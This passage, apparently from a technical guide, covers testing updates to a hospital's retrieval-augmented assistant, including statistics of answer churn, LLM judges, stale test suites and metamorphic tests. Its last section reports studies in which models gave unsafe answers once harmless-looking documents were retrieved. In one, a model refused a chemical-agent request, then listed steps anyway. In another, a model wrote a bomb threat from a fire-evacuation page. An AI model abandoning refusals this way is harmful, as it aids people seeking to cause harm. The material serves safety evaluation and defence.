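Some flips involve no error. Asked for the top three in the Grand National, a yearly British horse race, the system gave the 2013 result with one shard and the 2019 result with seven. Without a year in the question, either could be right. Asked when Rachel had her baby, the system changed its answer from April 4, 2002 to May 16, 2002, and neither date matched the reference. On six questions, the answer changed when the collection grew from one shard to three, then changed back with seven, so comparing only the first and last snapshots would have missed these changes.

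On average, the two snapshots shared only 1.19 of the eight documents retrieved for each question, and no question kept the same list. In the terms used for the hospital, the update reached every question. Yet answers from different snapshots agreed in meaning 79% of the time. An operator can therefore use reach to identify where answers could have changed, but it greatly overstates how many did.

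These results come from one family of models, one search service and one order of adding shards. V4-Flash was slightly more accurate on both datasets without retrieval. The hospital replaces 5% of a specialised collection each month, so its churn could be much lower, or concentrated in questions about a few drugs. Ning and Li also stress that churn isn't necessarily harmful. An answer that changes from "UNKNOWN" to the correct name adds as much churn as one that changes from right to wrong, and they say that positive churn alone doesn't justify blocking a release.

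The hospital can run the audit with fewer answers if it first computes the update's reach, because questions outside the reach have an expected excess of zero. If the update reaches 60 of 3,000 logged questions, the staff need 240 answers instead of 12,000. An excess of 30 points among those 60 is then 0.6 points across all 3,000. The list of stable flips is more useful than this total, because a pharmacist can read it to separate corrected doses from new mistakes. Where the staff already know how an answer should change, they can test for that change directly.

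### How many questions an accuracy comparison needs

An update that makes more answers wrong is bad even if churn is low, so accuracy still matters. The standard way to compare accuracy on the same questions is McNemar's test, which ignores questions that were right both times or wrong both times. If the update had no effect on accuracy, each remaining question would be equally likely to have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

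For example, suppose 30 of 500 questions go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time, so the net loss of 2 points isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A small set of questions can fail to reveal a large loss. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that the exact version of the significance test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. Five losses and no gains aren't enough, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. With 60 questions, six losses are 10 percentage points, so no smaller loss can be significant.

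The number of questions needed depends on the share that change between right and wrong (p) and the net loss the operator wants to detect (δ). Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula, which for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the loss becomes:

n = 7.85 × (p − δ²) / δ²

If 10% of questions change and the net loss is one point, then n = 7.85 × 0.0999 / 0.0001, or about 7,800 questions. The requirement varies widely:

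| Questions that change between right and wrong | Net loss to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | about 1,950 |
| 10% | 1 point | about 7,800 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | about 31,400 |
| 5% | 1 point | about 3,900 |
| 2% | 1 point | about 1,560 |

Comparing the two snapshots' answers to the same questions, known as pairing, means fewer questions are needed. If the hospital used different questions for each snapshot, detecting a drop from 80% to 79% would take roughly 25,000 questions per snapshot. Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models.

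The hospital can also keep the old answer and grade for every question outside the update's reach, so that random variation on those questions isn't counted as gains and losses. If the update reaches 2% of questions, at most 2% can change, and about 1,560 questions are enough (last row of the table). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about comparing video systems, where a gain of 3.0 points between systems that seldom disagreed was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between systems that often did.

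These figures assume the questions are independent. If the questions come in groups whose answers tend to change together, the number required is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average group size and r is the correlation within a group. If the hospital writes ten rephrasings of each question and r is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 550 questions are equivalent to 100 independent ones. In one comparison on a benchmark with 14 subjects, grouping by subject raised Kotawala's requirement from 432 questions to 13,621, which was more than the benchmark contained.

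The grading rule also has to stay the same for both snapshots. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The hospital's test, with 30 losses and 20 gains, found no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. The result is compatible with no loss, and also with almost 1,000 more wrong answers a month among the staff's 20,000 questions.

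A release rule that accepts any update without a statistically significant loss also makes it easier for a poorly tested update to pass, because a loss is harder to detect with fewer test questions. The operator should instead set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will accept, before running the test, and pass the update only if the data rule out a larger loss. With a margin of 3 points, the hospital's update fails, because the one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss is 4.3 points.

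In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both rules. They divided test questions into 32 groups of 512 and made one group 2.2 points worse, just over the margin of 2. The "no significant harm" rule released this update in 99.7% of trials, and a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. Most of those releases would have done little extra damage, because the update exceeded the margin by only 0.2 points. But the rule also became more permissive as the number of groups grew, because the usual correction for testing many groups requires stronger evidence of harm in each. With a single group, the rule released the update in 92.7% of trials.

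The non-inferiority test needs no such correction if the update has to pass in every group. An update that is too harmful in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and so at most a 5% chance of being released, however many other groups there are. The hospital could therefore set a separate margin for questions about children's doses. The drawback is that each added group gives a good update another chance to fail.

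Tight margins require a lot of data. If 10% of questions change between right and wrong and the true loss is zero, the hospital needs about 1,550 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 6,200 with a margin of 1 point. If the true loss is 1 point, the 2-point margin also takes about 6,200, because only one point separates the true loss from the limit. Zhang and colleagues had too little data when they tried to certify updates to a small network that reads handwritten digits. With 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of 3 points, every update failed, including those from a second experiment in which average accuracy rose.

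If the staff take out a few passages after a failure and run the same test again, each attempt gives the update another chance to pass by luck. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 candidate updates that were all slightly too harmful, releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. The hospital can use one set of questions to fix the update and a fresh set for the final test. It also has to track the total loss over time, since a loss that is acceptable in one month may not be if it recurs every month.

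Few published claims that two models are equivalent meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance.

### When a language model does the grading

Hospital staff don't have time to grade thousands of answers by hand, so a language model usually grades them. Its errors can shift the results by more than the margins above.

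Two numbers describe a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The accuracy that the judge reports is then:

reported accuracy = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judge graded answers to legal questions that people had also graded. It accepted 85% of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 97% of the incorrect ones (its specificity), so it reported an accuracy of 62.1% when people had found 72.0%. It often rejected answers that were correct but not specific enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this bias by having people grade a sample of the answers, estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from that sample, and using them to adjust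 the accuracy the judge reported.

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both snapshots, the measured change in accuracy is smaller than the real change but has the same direction. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a real loss of 2 points appears as 1.7. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that the serious problem is a judge whose error rates differ between the two snapshots. Suppose true accuracy is 80% before and after an update, but the judge's sensitivity drops from 90% to 87% on the new answers. Reported accuracy then falls from 73.0% to 70.6%, a loss of 2.4 points, even though true accuracy did not change. Asking more questions reduces the sampling error but does not correct this bias.

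An update to a knowledge base could easily cause judges to reject valid answers because they differ from the reference answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges rejected about 5% of plainly correct answers but 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference. If a new guideline recommends an equally good alternative drug, a judge using the old reference answers may mark the assistant down for following the guideline. The hospital should update the reference answers along with the guidelines, then regrade both snapshots against the updated answers.

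Adding judges helps less than one might expect. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge. Judges can also err in opposite directions. *RUMBA* (2026) found that 64% of one judge's errors on right-or-wrong decisions were too harsh, while 77% of another's were too generous.

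*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two systems is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one system may not suit the other. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore recommends checking the judge on the comparison the operator will make. In its case study, correcting for the judge's errors moved the result in the right direction, but the result was still too uncertain to replace ratings from people who judged the answers in pairs. For the hospital, this means having pharmacists grade a sample of old and new answers side by side.

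Excess answer churn is less sensitive to a judge's errors because it subtracts one disagreement rate from another. If the judge wrongly separates 5% of matching pairs and wrongly merges 10% of differing ones in both kinds of comparison, the measured churn is 85% of the true churn. Ning and Li had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejudge 1,400 pairs of answers. Its labels matched the original judge's on 95.7% of them, and churn on those questions was 11.0 points instead of 9.5. No people checked the labels, so the two models could still have made the same mistakes. A judge that treats 5 mg and 50 mg as equivalent would be dangerous in a hospital, but ordinary software can compare the numbers and units before the answers go to the judge.

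### Release, block or escalate

The hospital needs a rule for acting on its results. In *SURE* (2026), Han, Jung and Lee propose one for updates to a model's weights. They compare the old and new models on a fixed set of safety tests, declare their choice of judge beforehand, and use an exact paired test to detect new failures. The outcome is "release", "block" or "escalate". A short record lists the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, how sensitive the result is to the choice of test, and how the judge compares with people.

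The choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of statistical test. Han and colleagues tried 12 judges on ten pairs of models. Different paired tests gave the same decision in 95 of 96 comparisons. The judges blocked 56 of the 120 combinations of judge and pair, but no pair was blocked by all 12, so the judges must have disagreed about at least six of the ten pairs. Labels from five people on 300 cases also showed that some judges were stable but uninformative, as a judge that accepts everything would be.

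The rule can be adapted to a knowledge base, although Han and colleagues tested it only on models. The hospital might release an update if it meets the non-inferiority margin for every group of questions and a pharmacist finds no dangerous answer among the stable flips. It would block the update if the pharmacist finds one, or if the data show a loss larger than the margin. A person would review any other update, including the one with 30 losses and 20 gains, because its true loss could plausibly be above or below 3 points. The reviewer could read the 50 questions whose answers changed or ask for a larger test.

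*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar rule for retrieval-augmented systems. Missing results never count as a pass, so if the judge crashes on a question, the update can't go through without a manual review. If the operator has marked a check as blocking, failing it on a single question blocks the whole update. This is reasonable for a check that rarely makes mistakes, such as a comparison of doses. But if a language model is the judge and it wrongly fails one answer in a thousand, a test of 3,000 questions has a 95% chance of blocking a good update.

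Blocking an update can also be dangerous, because the old version may be out of date. Zhang and colleagues go back to the old version whenever the evidence is too weak, on the grounds that it can't be worse than itself. That works if the model's task stays the same, but a hospital's old snapshot still gives the old maximum dose after the regulator has lowered it. If the monthly update fails its test, a pharmacist should check the answers that the dose correction affects, so that the correction can go live without the rest of the update.

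## Testing that answers change only when they should

When the guideline committee halves a maximum dose, the assistant should change its answers about that dose and no others. Excess answer churn counts corrections and new mistakes alike, so the hospital also needs tests with expected results.

### The fixed suite

Most software teams keep a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that they rerun after each change. In Zhou's framework for regulated software, the core of the suite is a golden set, in which experts pair representative questions with reference answers or with facts that any answer must contain. The software checks, for example, that an answer about the timing of a study visit includes the correct range of days, however it is worded, and that the system retrieved and cited the right documents. The full suite adds requests that the assistant should refuse, tests for privacy leaks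 and bias, and cases from earlier failures.

Zhou would run the suite after any change to the model, the prompt template or the retriever's ranking, and after "major" updates to the documents. The framework doesn't define "major", so an edit that halves a dose might not count, because it changes only one number. A safer rule for the hospital is to run every suite question whose top-ten list has changed, however small the edit. Zhou also proposes tiers of testing, in which a new model supplier triggers the full suite and a minor prompt change triggers part of it. The framework sets no pass marks. It draws on experience with an assistant for a clinical research platform, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations.

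*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends golden sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change, and optimistically claims that this is enough to detect regressions with statistical confidence. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong, 200 questions can reliably reveal only a net loss of at least about 6 percentage points. The paper concedes that its own suites of 30 cases per task are "not sized to estimate production reliability". A suite this small is more useful as a list of specific answers that must not go wrong.

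### How a fixed suite goes out of date

Suppose a test asks for a drug's maximum daily dose, with 10 mg as the expected answer, and the committee then lowers the maximum to 5 mg. If the update works, the assistant answers 5 mg and fails the test. If the update goes wrong, perhaps because the old passage is still in the index, the assistant answers 10 mg and passes. Such a test therefore gives the wrong result for the question the update was meant to change, and a hospital that blocks any update with a failed test would block the correction.

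In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common outdated answers are in five popular benchmarks. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and looked up the current answers in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched. One benchmark from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country. When they put the questions to eight language models, up to 24% of a model's answers were marked wrong even though they matched the current facts.

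Some of those mismatches are probably errors in the automated lookup, which was correct for about 90% of a checked sample. The 64% comes from a set of yes-or-no questions, where random guesses would disagree with the stored answers only half the time. The same set shows how a stale answer can pass. Each question comes with a supporting passage. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current facts 2.7 points more often than with the stored answers. With the passages, it agreed with the stored answers 12.2 points more often than with the current facts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that many passages contained outdated facts and drew the model towards obsolete answers. An old protocol left in the hospital's index could have the same effect.

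Test suites also become less useful as models learn more. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) describes how benchmark questions end up in training data, after which a model can answer them without any documents. The hospital's questions are private, but a new model may have learned the guidelines behind them. Whenever the model changes, the staff can ask it each question without any passages. If it still answers correctly, passing the test for that question no longer shows that the search is working.

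### Keeping the expected answers current

The hospital can store each expected answer with the passage it comes from and the version of that passage. *GrowOVER* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) automated this for about 12,000 Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 wrote questions from the August 2023 text, and the software recorded the sentences that supported each answer. Every month until December, the software compared the new text with the previous month's. It kept a question only if all of its supporting sentences were unchanged, and GPT-4 wrote new questions from new or changed sentences. For a changed sentence, GPT-4 received both versions and had to write a question with a different answer in each. One such answer was the footballer Lionel Messi's all-time rank for free-kick goals, which went from ninth to fifth.

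The software counted two sentences as the same if their similarity was above 0.99 or if the old one implied the new one. Because the vectors for 5 mg and 50 mg can be nearly identical, the hospital should compare the exact text instead. A sentence can also become out of date without being edited, for example when a regulator's new warning overrides a guideline. The staff can catch many of these cases by reviewing the expected answer to any suite question whose top-ten list changes.

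Ko and colleagues also scored changed and unchanged facts separately. They tested a retrieval system built on Llama 2, a small model they had also trained on the August articles. In September, the system scored 43.1 out of 100 on unchanged facts and 24.9 on changed ones. Its overall score was 42.5 because few of the questions concerned changed facts. Newer models may have a smaller gap, but an overall score can still hide failures on the facts an update was supposed to correct.

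Another remedy is to write new tests along with each document change. *DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) does this for Russian news. Its software finds what is new since the last version of the collection, extracts the facts, and discards any already in Wikidata, a public database. A language model turns the rest into questions, some of which combine two facts, such as which country is home to the company that sold 2,139 cars. The software then drops any question that small models can answer without the text. It stores every score with the version of the dataset, so nobody compares results from different versions by mistake. An automatic judge also screens the questions and answers, and human raters agreed with 95% of the answers it accepted as correct. At that rate, one expected answer in twenty could be wrong, so a pharmacist should confirm any that involve a dose.

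Tests written from documents can also cover parts nobody thought to ask about. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) splits each document into sections and uses each section for only one question. It favours passages that are hard to read and adds questions the documents can't answer. In 72,000 runs with 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, it produced 21,633 failures, 6.6% more than a simpler way of generating questions. Language models wrote the tests and judged the results, so some failures may be faults in the tests.

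Some public benchmarks refresh their answers instead. According to *OKBench* (2025), people update the roughly 600 answers in the FreshQA benchmark by hand, which is expensive. *OKBench* proposes a fully automated pipeline that builds new questions from recent facts. Another benchmark, PAT-Questions, gets its current answers by querying Wikidata, as *RARE* (2025) describes. A hospital with a drug database could do the same for maximum doses, as long as its passages come from a separate source.

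### Testing the change instead of the answer

For many questions, nobody has written down a correct answer. Metamorphic testing works without one by checking how two outputs relate. For example, replacing a word in a film review with a synonym shouldn't change whether a program classifies the review as positive. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a researcher named Chen.

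Kim and colleagues apply this to changes in a knowledge base. They record the system's answer, change the documents or the retriever's settings, ask the same question again and compare the two answers. The expected relation depends on the change:

- If the change leaves the relevant facts alone, the new answer should mean the same as the old one.
- If the change alters a relevant fact, the new answer should differ from the old one and agree with the new fact.

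They also expect a system to express uncertainty when its supporting evidence disappears. For a question about the maximum dose of a drug, the hospital's tests could look like this:

| Change to the knowledge base | Old answer | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff add a page on visiting hours | 10 mg | 10 mg | Any other dose, or no answer |
| The committee replaces 10 mg with 5 mg | 10 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg, 50 mg, or no answer |
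| The committee withdraws the protocol without a replacement | 10 mg | The assistant reports that it has no current guidance | 10 mg |

The first test doesn't require anyone to know the correct dose, so it also passes a wrong answer that stays wrong. In the second test, the staff should check that the new answer is correct, because the assistant could change its answer from 10 mg to 50 mg and still be wrong. The update shouldn't change the answers about other drugs' doses, so the staff should also ask about a few drugs with similar names. In the third test, the assistant might still answer 10 mg because the model learned the dose in training or because another passage repeats it.

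Kim and colleagues' experiments don't include the third case, since none of their changes removes evidence. Their rule for refusals is also too lenient for the hospital. They count a refusal as a failure if the relevant facts are unchanged but as a pass if the facts have changed, so an assistant that responded to every dose correction with "I don't know" would pass. The hospital should accept a refusal only when the answer is no longer in the knowledge base.

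### Eleven kinds of change

Kim and colleagues made 11 kinds of change, which they call mutations. They applied all 11 before indexing, so that the system had to search again with the changed documents or settings. They also applied eight of them after retrieval, directly to the passage in the prompt. Changing the passage directly takes less work because it needs no new index, and it shows whether the language model alone causes an error.

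The table gives the share of tests that broke the expected relation. Each range runs from the best to the worst of five datasets.

| Mutation | Before indexing | After retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Add off-topic sentences | 2.9–11.4% | 1.0–9.3% |
| Add fragments of code, data or web addresses | 1.3–7.4% | 2.3–9.0% |
| Add garbled sentences | 1.9–8.2% | 2.0–9.3% |
| Add a contradictory statement | 11.5–27.6% | 18.0–27.0% |
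| Add on-topic filler without facts | 1.4–7.8% | 2.0–9.3% |
| Add typing errors | 2.3–9.0% | 1.9–9.7% |
| Merge neighbouring passages | 2.3–8.1% | not applicable |
| Split passages | 5.0–14.7% | 2.0–9.0% |
| Shift passage boundaries | 7.3–11.0% | 1.3–8.3% |
| Swap the embedding model | 0–13.6% | not applicable |
| Retrieve three passages instead of one | 2.1–9.3% | not applicable |

Four of the datasets consist of questions about financial documents. The fifth, RepLiQA, uses invented stories that could not have been in any model's training data. Each dataset had 300 questions and each question had 19 tests, for a total of 28,500 tests. Average violation rates for the five datasets ranged from 6.0% to 8.1% before indexing and from 4.9% to 10.2% after retrieval.

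In one RepLiQA test, the system first gave a minor ankle sprain as a runner's main obstacle in training for a marathon. After the passage boundaries shifted, its answer changed to her struggle to balance running with a full-time job. The facts in the documents had not changed, but the search had returned a different passage.

The tests run after retrieval use fewer resources, but they can't replace the others. On the four financial datasets, both methods found only 12% to 18% of the faults that at least one of them found. The overlap was 45% on RepLiQA, where each question concerns one short document and both methods tend to give the model similar text.

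### How well the tests find faults

Kim and colleagues compared their method with RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for retrieval systems. One RAGAS score measures how far the retrieved passages support the answer, so it can be high when a wrong passage supports a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues counted any RAGAS score below 0.3 as a detected fault and used the datasets' reference answers to decide which faults were real.

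Their method had an F1 score of 0.927 on RepLiQA and 1.000 on the other datasets. The best RAGAS result was 0.570, also on RepLiQA, but RAGAS wasn't designed to compare answers before and after a change. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the financial answers are single numbers and the study included only questions that the system had first answered correctly, so comparing a new answer with the old one is almost the same as comparing it with the reference. The RepLiQA result is more informative because a language model had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing.

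Two of the researchers checked the language model judge on 100 pairs of answers from RepLiQA, and each agreed with it on 93% to 95% of them. Most of the disagreements were over partial matches, such as "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023", which the judge treated as equivalent. Only four of the 100 pairs were violations, so the check provides little evidence about how well the judge recognises them.

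They also tried three remedies: retrieving more passages, adding a reranker, and replacing the language model, GPT-5-mini, with the stronger GPT-5.4. At least one remedy worked for 43.1% of the faults, but no single remedy fixed more than a third of the faults it was tried on. The share fixed by at least one remedy was 47% to 63% on the financial datasets but only 10% on RepLiQA, where the answers are written in ordinary sentences. The hospital's answers are probably more like those in RepLiQA, so the hospital shouldn't count on a better model to solve the problem.

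The violation rates may not carry over to the hospital either, because the study used one model and a system that retrieved only one passage per question by default. The study also excluded questions with wrong answers that an update should fix, and questions about facts that the model already knew and might keep repeating after a correction. The changes were artificial, and randomly inserted sentences are quite different from a committee's revision of a guideline. The hospital can avoid that last problem by testing its real monthly updates. A pharmacist would mark which answers should change, and repeated runs would show which differences are only random variation.

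### Which errors do the most damage

Contradictory statements caused by far the most violations, but the rates don't show how often they led to a false answer. In these tests, a system passed if it adopted the new statement or pointed out the conflict, and failed if it ignored the statement. One system failed because it kept saying that a yoga studio had launched virtual reality meditation classes after the researchers inserted a contradictory claim. That would be the right response to a poisoned passage. A certified vote that protects an answer from one bad passage would fail such a test by design. In another case, a stronger model adopted an inserted falsehood, and Kim and colleagues inconsistently described this as a fault that persisted.

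Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, used the opposite rule, under which the original answer always stays correct. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles, and a language model wrote 12 damaged versions of each, with four kinds of error at three levels of severity. They then tested five models on 700 of the questions. In each test of a damaged knowledge base, all the retrieved articles had the same kind and level of damage. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three levels:

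| Model | No documents | Clean | Wrong fact | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 92.2% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 88.6% | 94.0% |

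Documents with wrong facts reduced every model's accuracy below its score without any documents, while off-topic text did little harm. A test on clean documents would not have predicted the differences between models, since all five scored at least 98.6%. A test without documents, where Qwen3-32B did better than Claude Opus 4.6, would not have predicted them either. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests with damaged documents whenever the model changes.

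Severity mattered less than the kind of error, except that moderate contradictions did more damage than subtle or obvious ones for four of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions but about 56% with subtle or obvious ones. The subtle ones were hedged and the obvious ones were blunt, so a plausible, fairly confident claim may be the most misleading. But a language model assigned the severity levels and no people checked them, and for some models the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

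The typo result would be dangerous to apply to doses. The articles name the correct option by its letter, and the typos changed a number but not the letter, so a model could choose the right letter even when the number was wrong. The hospital's assistant has no letters to choose from, so if a typo in a passage turns 5 mg into the wrong dose of 50 mg, the assistant is likely to repeat it.

Yang and colleagues also let the models search all the articles together, and about 79% of the articles they retrieved were damaged. Accuracy then ranged from 74.7% to 95.0%, well above each model's worst results, because the models still retrieved some clean articles. A hospital that mixes all its planted errors into one test could miss the kind that does the most harm.

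A model that resists wrong facts may also resist corrections. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when the documents were wrong, possibly because it relied more on what it had learned in training. If it relied on its training after the committee halved a dose, it would give the old dose. *RAGSTRESS* doesn't test for this, so the hospital needs to test the assistant with both false statements that it should reject and genuine corrections that it should adopt. Only someone who knows which statements are false and which are corrections can write the expected results.

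### Questions nobody wrote

Suppose the hospital's suite has 200 questions and the monthly update changes the prompts for 2% of them, or four questions. Even if the model passes all 200, only those four results show how it handles a changed prompt.

Staff can write tests for the update to cover more of the questions it affects, but they can include only the questions they think of. They might test the new maximum dose and the dose in kidney disease but miss a nurse's question about a patient on dialysis who also takes a second drug. The rule of three doesn't apply to these tests because they aren't a random sample.

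Under the first relation, an irrelevant change should not alter the answer. Testing this requires no reference answers, so the hospital can use thousands of logged questions as well as the ones its staff thought of. For questions that nobody has asked yet, the hospital has to rely on the checks at entry and on finding mistakes after release.

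## How harmless documents can produce unsafe answers

A hospital that screens its documents and leaves the answers unchecked relies on this argument:

1. The language model is safe.
2. Every document in the knowledge base is safe.
3. Therefore the assistant's answers are safe.

An answer is safe if it doesn't help anyone cause harm, for example by explaining how to commit a crime. Evidence that the model is safe usually comes from asking it harmful questions without any documents. Evidence that the documents are harmless comes from checking them one at a time. But the model reads the question and ten passages together before answering, and neither test covers that combination.

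### Unsafe answers from safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B. They asked 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five documents found by keyword search in Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the documents and 9.2% with them.

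Llama-3-8B gave most of its unsafe answers when the retrieved documents appeared safe. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged a document in only 5.3% of the retrieved sets, and 81.8% of the unsafe answers came from the other sets. These figures imply that the model answered unsafely about 32% of the time with a flagged document and about 8% of the time without one. Harmful documents raised the rate, but the rate with apparently safe documents was still more than 20 times the rate with no documents. Llama Guard probably missed some harmful documents because it was trained mainly on model responses.

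An and colleagues also looked at how safe each model was without retrieval and how well it used documents. Models that were safer without retrieval were usually safer with it too, but a model that uses documents poorly can look safe only because it fails to find the answer.

The unsafe answers showed two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a document about police GPS trackers into advice on evading the police. In other cases, once the model began to respond, it added harmful details from its training, which screening the documents can't catch.

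### What later studies found

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves instead of running a search, so they could vary one thing at a time. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, so lower is better:

| Model | No documents | One document has the answer | Related documents without the answer | Unrelated documents |
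|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The full benchmark has 987 harmful questions, each with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. All the documents came from Wikipedia, which few people would call a dangerous source, so an operator could easily make the mistake of believing the second premise about such a collection.

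Three automatic judges also rated the answers for harm. Related documents without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused a request about a chemical agent when it had no documents. With related documents, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer and then listed the steps anyway. Qwen fell from third safest of the five models without documents to least safe with related ones, so the hospital can't rely on a safety ranking of models tested without documents. Every model gave its safest answers with unrelated documents, so prompt length is unlikely to explain the increase in harmful answers.

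Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that even pages warning against a harmful act can make a model more likely to help with it. They paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full help). Eight open models averaged 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with a page that opposed the act and 2.91 with a page that supported it. For example, a fire warden's page about evacuating a building led one model to write a detailed bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. Off-topic pages lowered the average to 1.72 in prompts with the same wording, so the wording doesn't explain the increase with on-topic pages.

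Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page activates harmful knowledge the model already has. The harmful details in the model's answers were often missing from the page, and the model refused again when they masked the page's topic words. Summarising the pages or splitting them into passages didn't remove the effect.

The two studies largely agree on the three models they share, though they seem to disagree about how common the problem is. With pages that opposed the harmful act, Qwen's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while the scores for Gemma and Llama hardly changed. Four of the eight models in the study by Nawal and colleagues are Qwen models, which probably raised the study's average.

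None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, but Nawal and colleagues tested six larger commercial or widely used models from earlier years. Pages that opposed the act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, and two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. The effect may be small in the best current models, but an operator has to measure it on its own model.

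Telling a model to be careful helps only partly. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval and 57% with one kind of web search. Telling it to consider safety before searching and answering raised the second figure to 73%. On another set, with Wikipedia, it refused less often with the same instructions (76%) than without them (85%). Training may work better. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that rewarding safe search queries cut harmful answers by over 90% compared with an agent trained only to be useful, though it tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

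### Knowledge that retrieval restores

A model can also seem safe because its developers kept dangerous knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. These models scored close to chance on one test of related knowledge and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training.

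O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well without any change to their weights. Circuit breaking, a further kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

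The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the result shows that the models could read the answer but not that they could plan an attack. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a model adds little if the attacker can search the same sources directly. This is less reassuring for a private knowledge base, which may hold documents that outsiders can't find.

They suggest that a company could let only trusted users query a database of such knowledge. Changing access rights at the hospital is therefore a safety matter. If the hospital opens its infectious-disease laboratory's protocols to all staff, the assistant can use them to answer any employee's questions.

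### Harmless documents that combine into harm

Suppose a published case report describes an unnamed 34-year-old with a rare disease who became severely depressed. A fundraising page names a 34-year-old patient with the same disease, who agreed to appear there. Both documents can pass a privacy check, but an assistant that retrieves them together could tell a user that the named patient has depression. Similarly, a floor plan, a night rota and a schedule of alarm tests could together help someone steal drugs.

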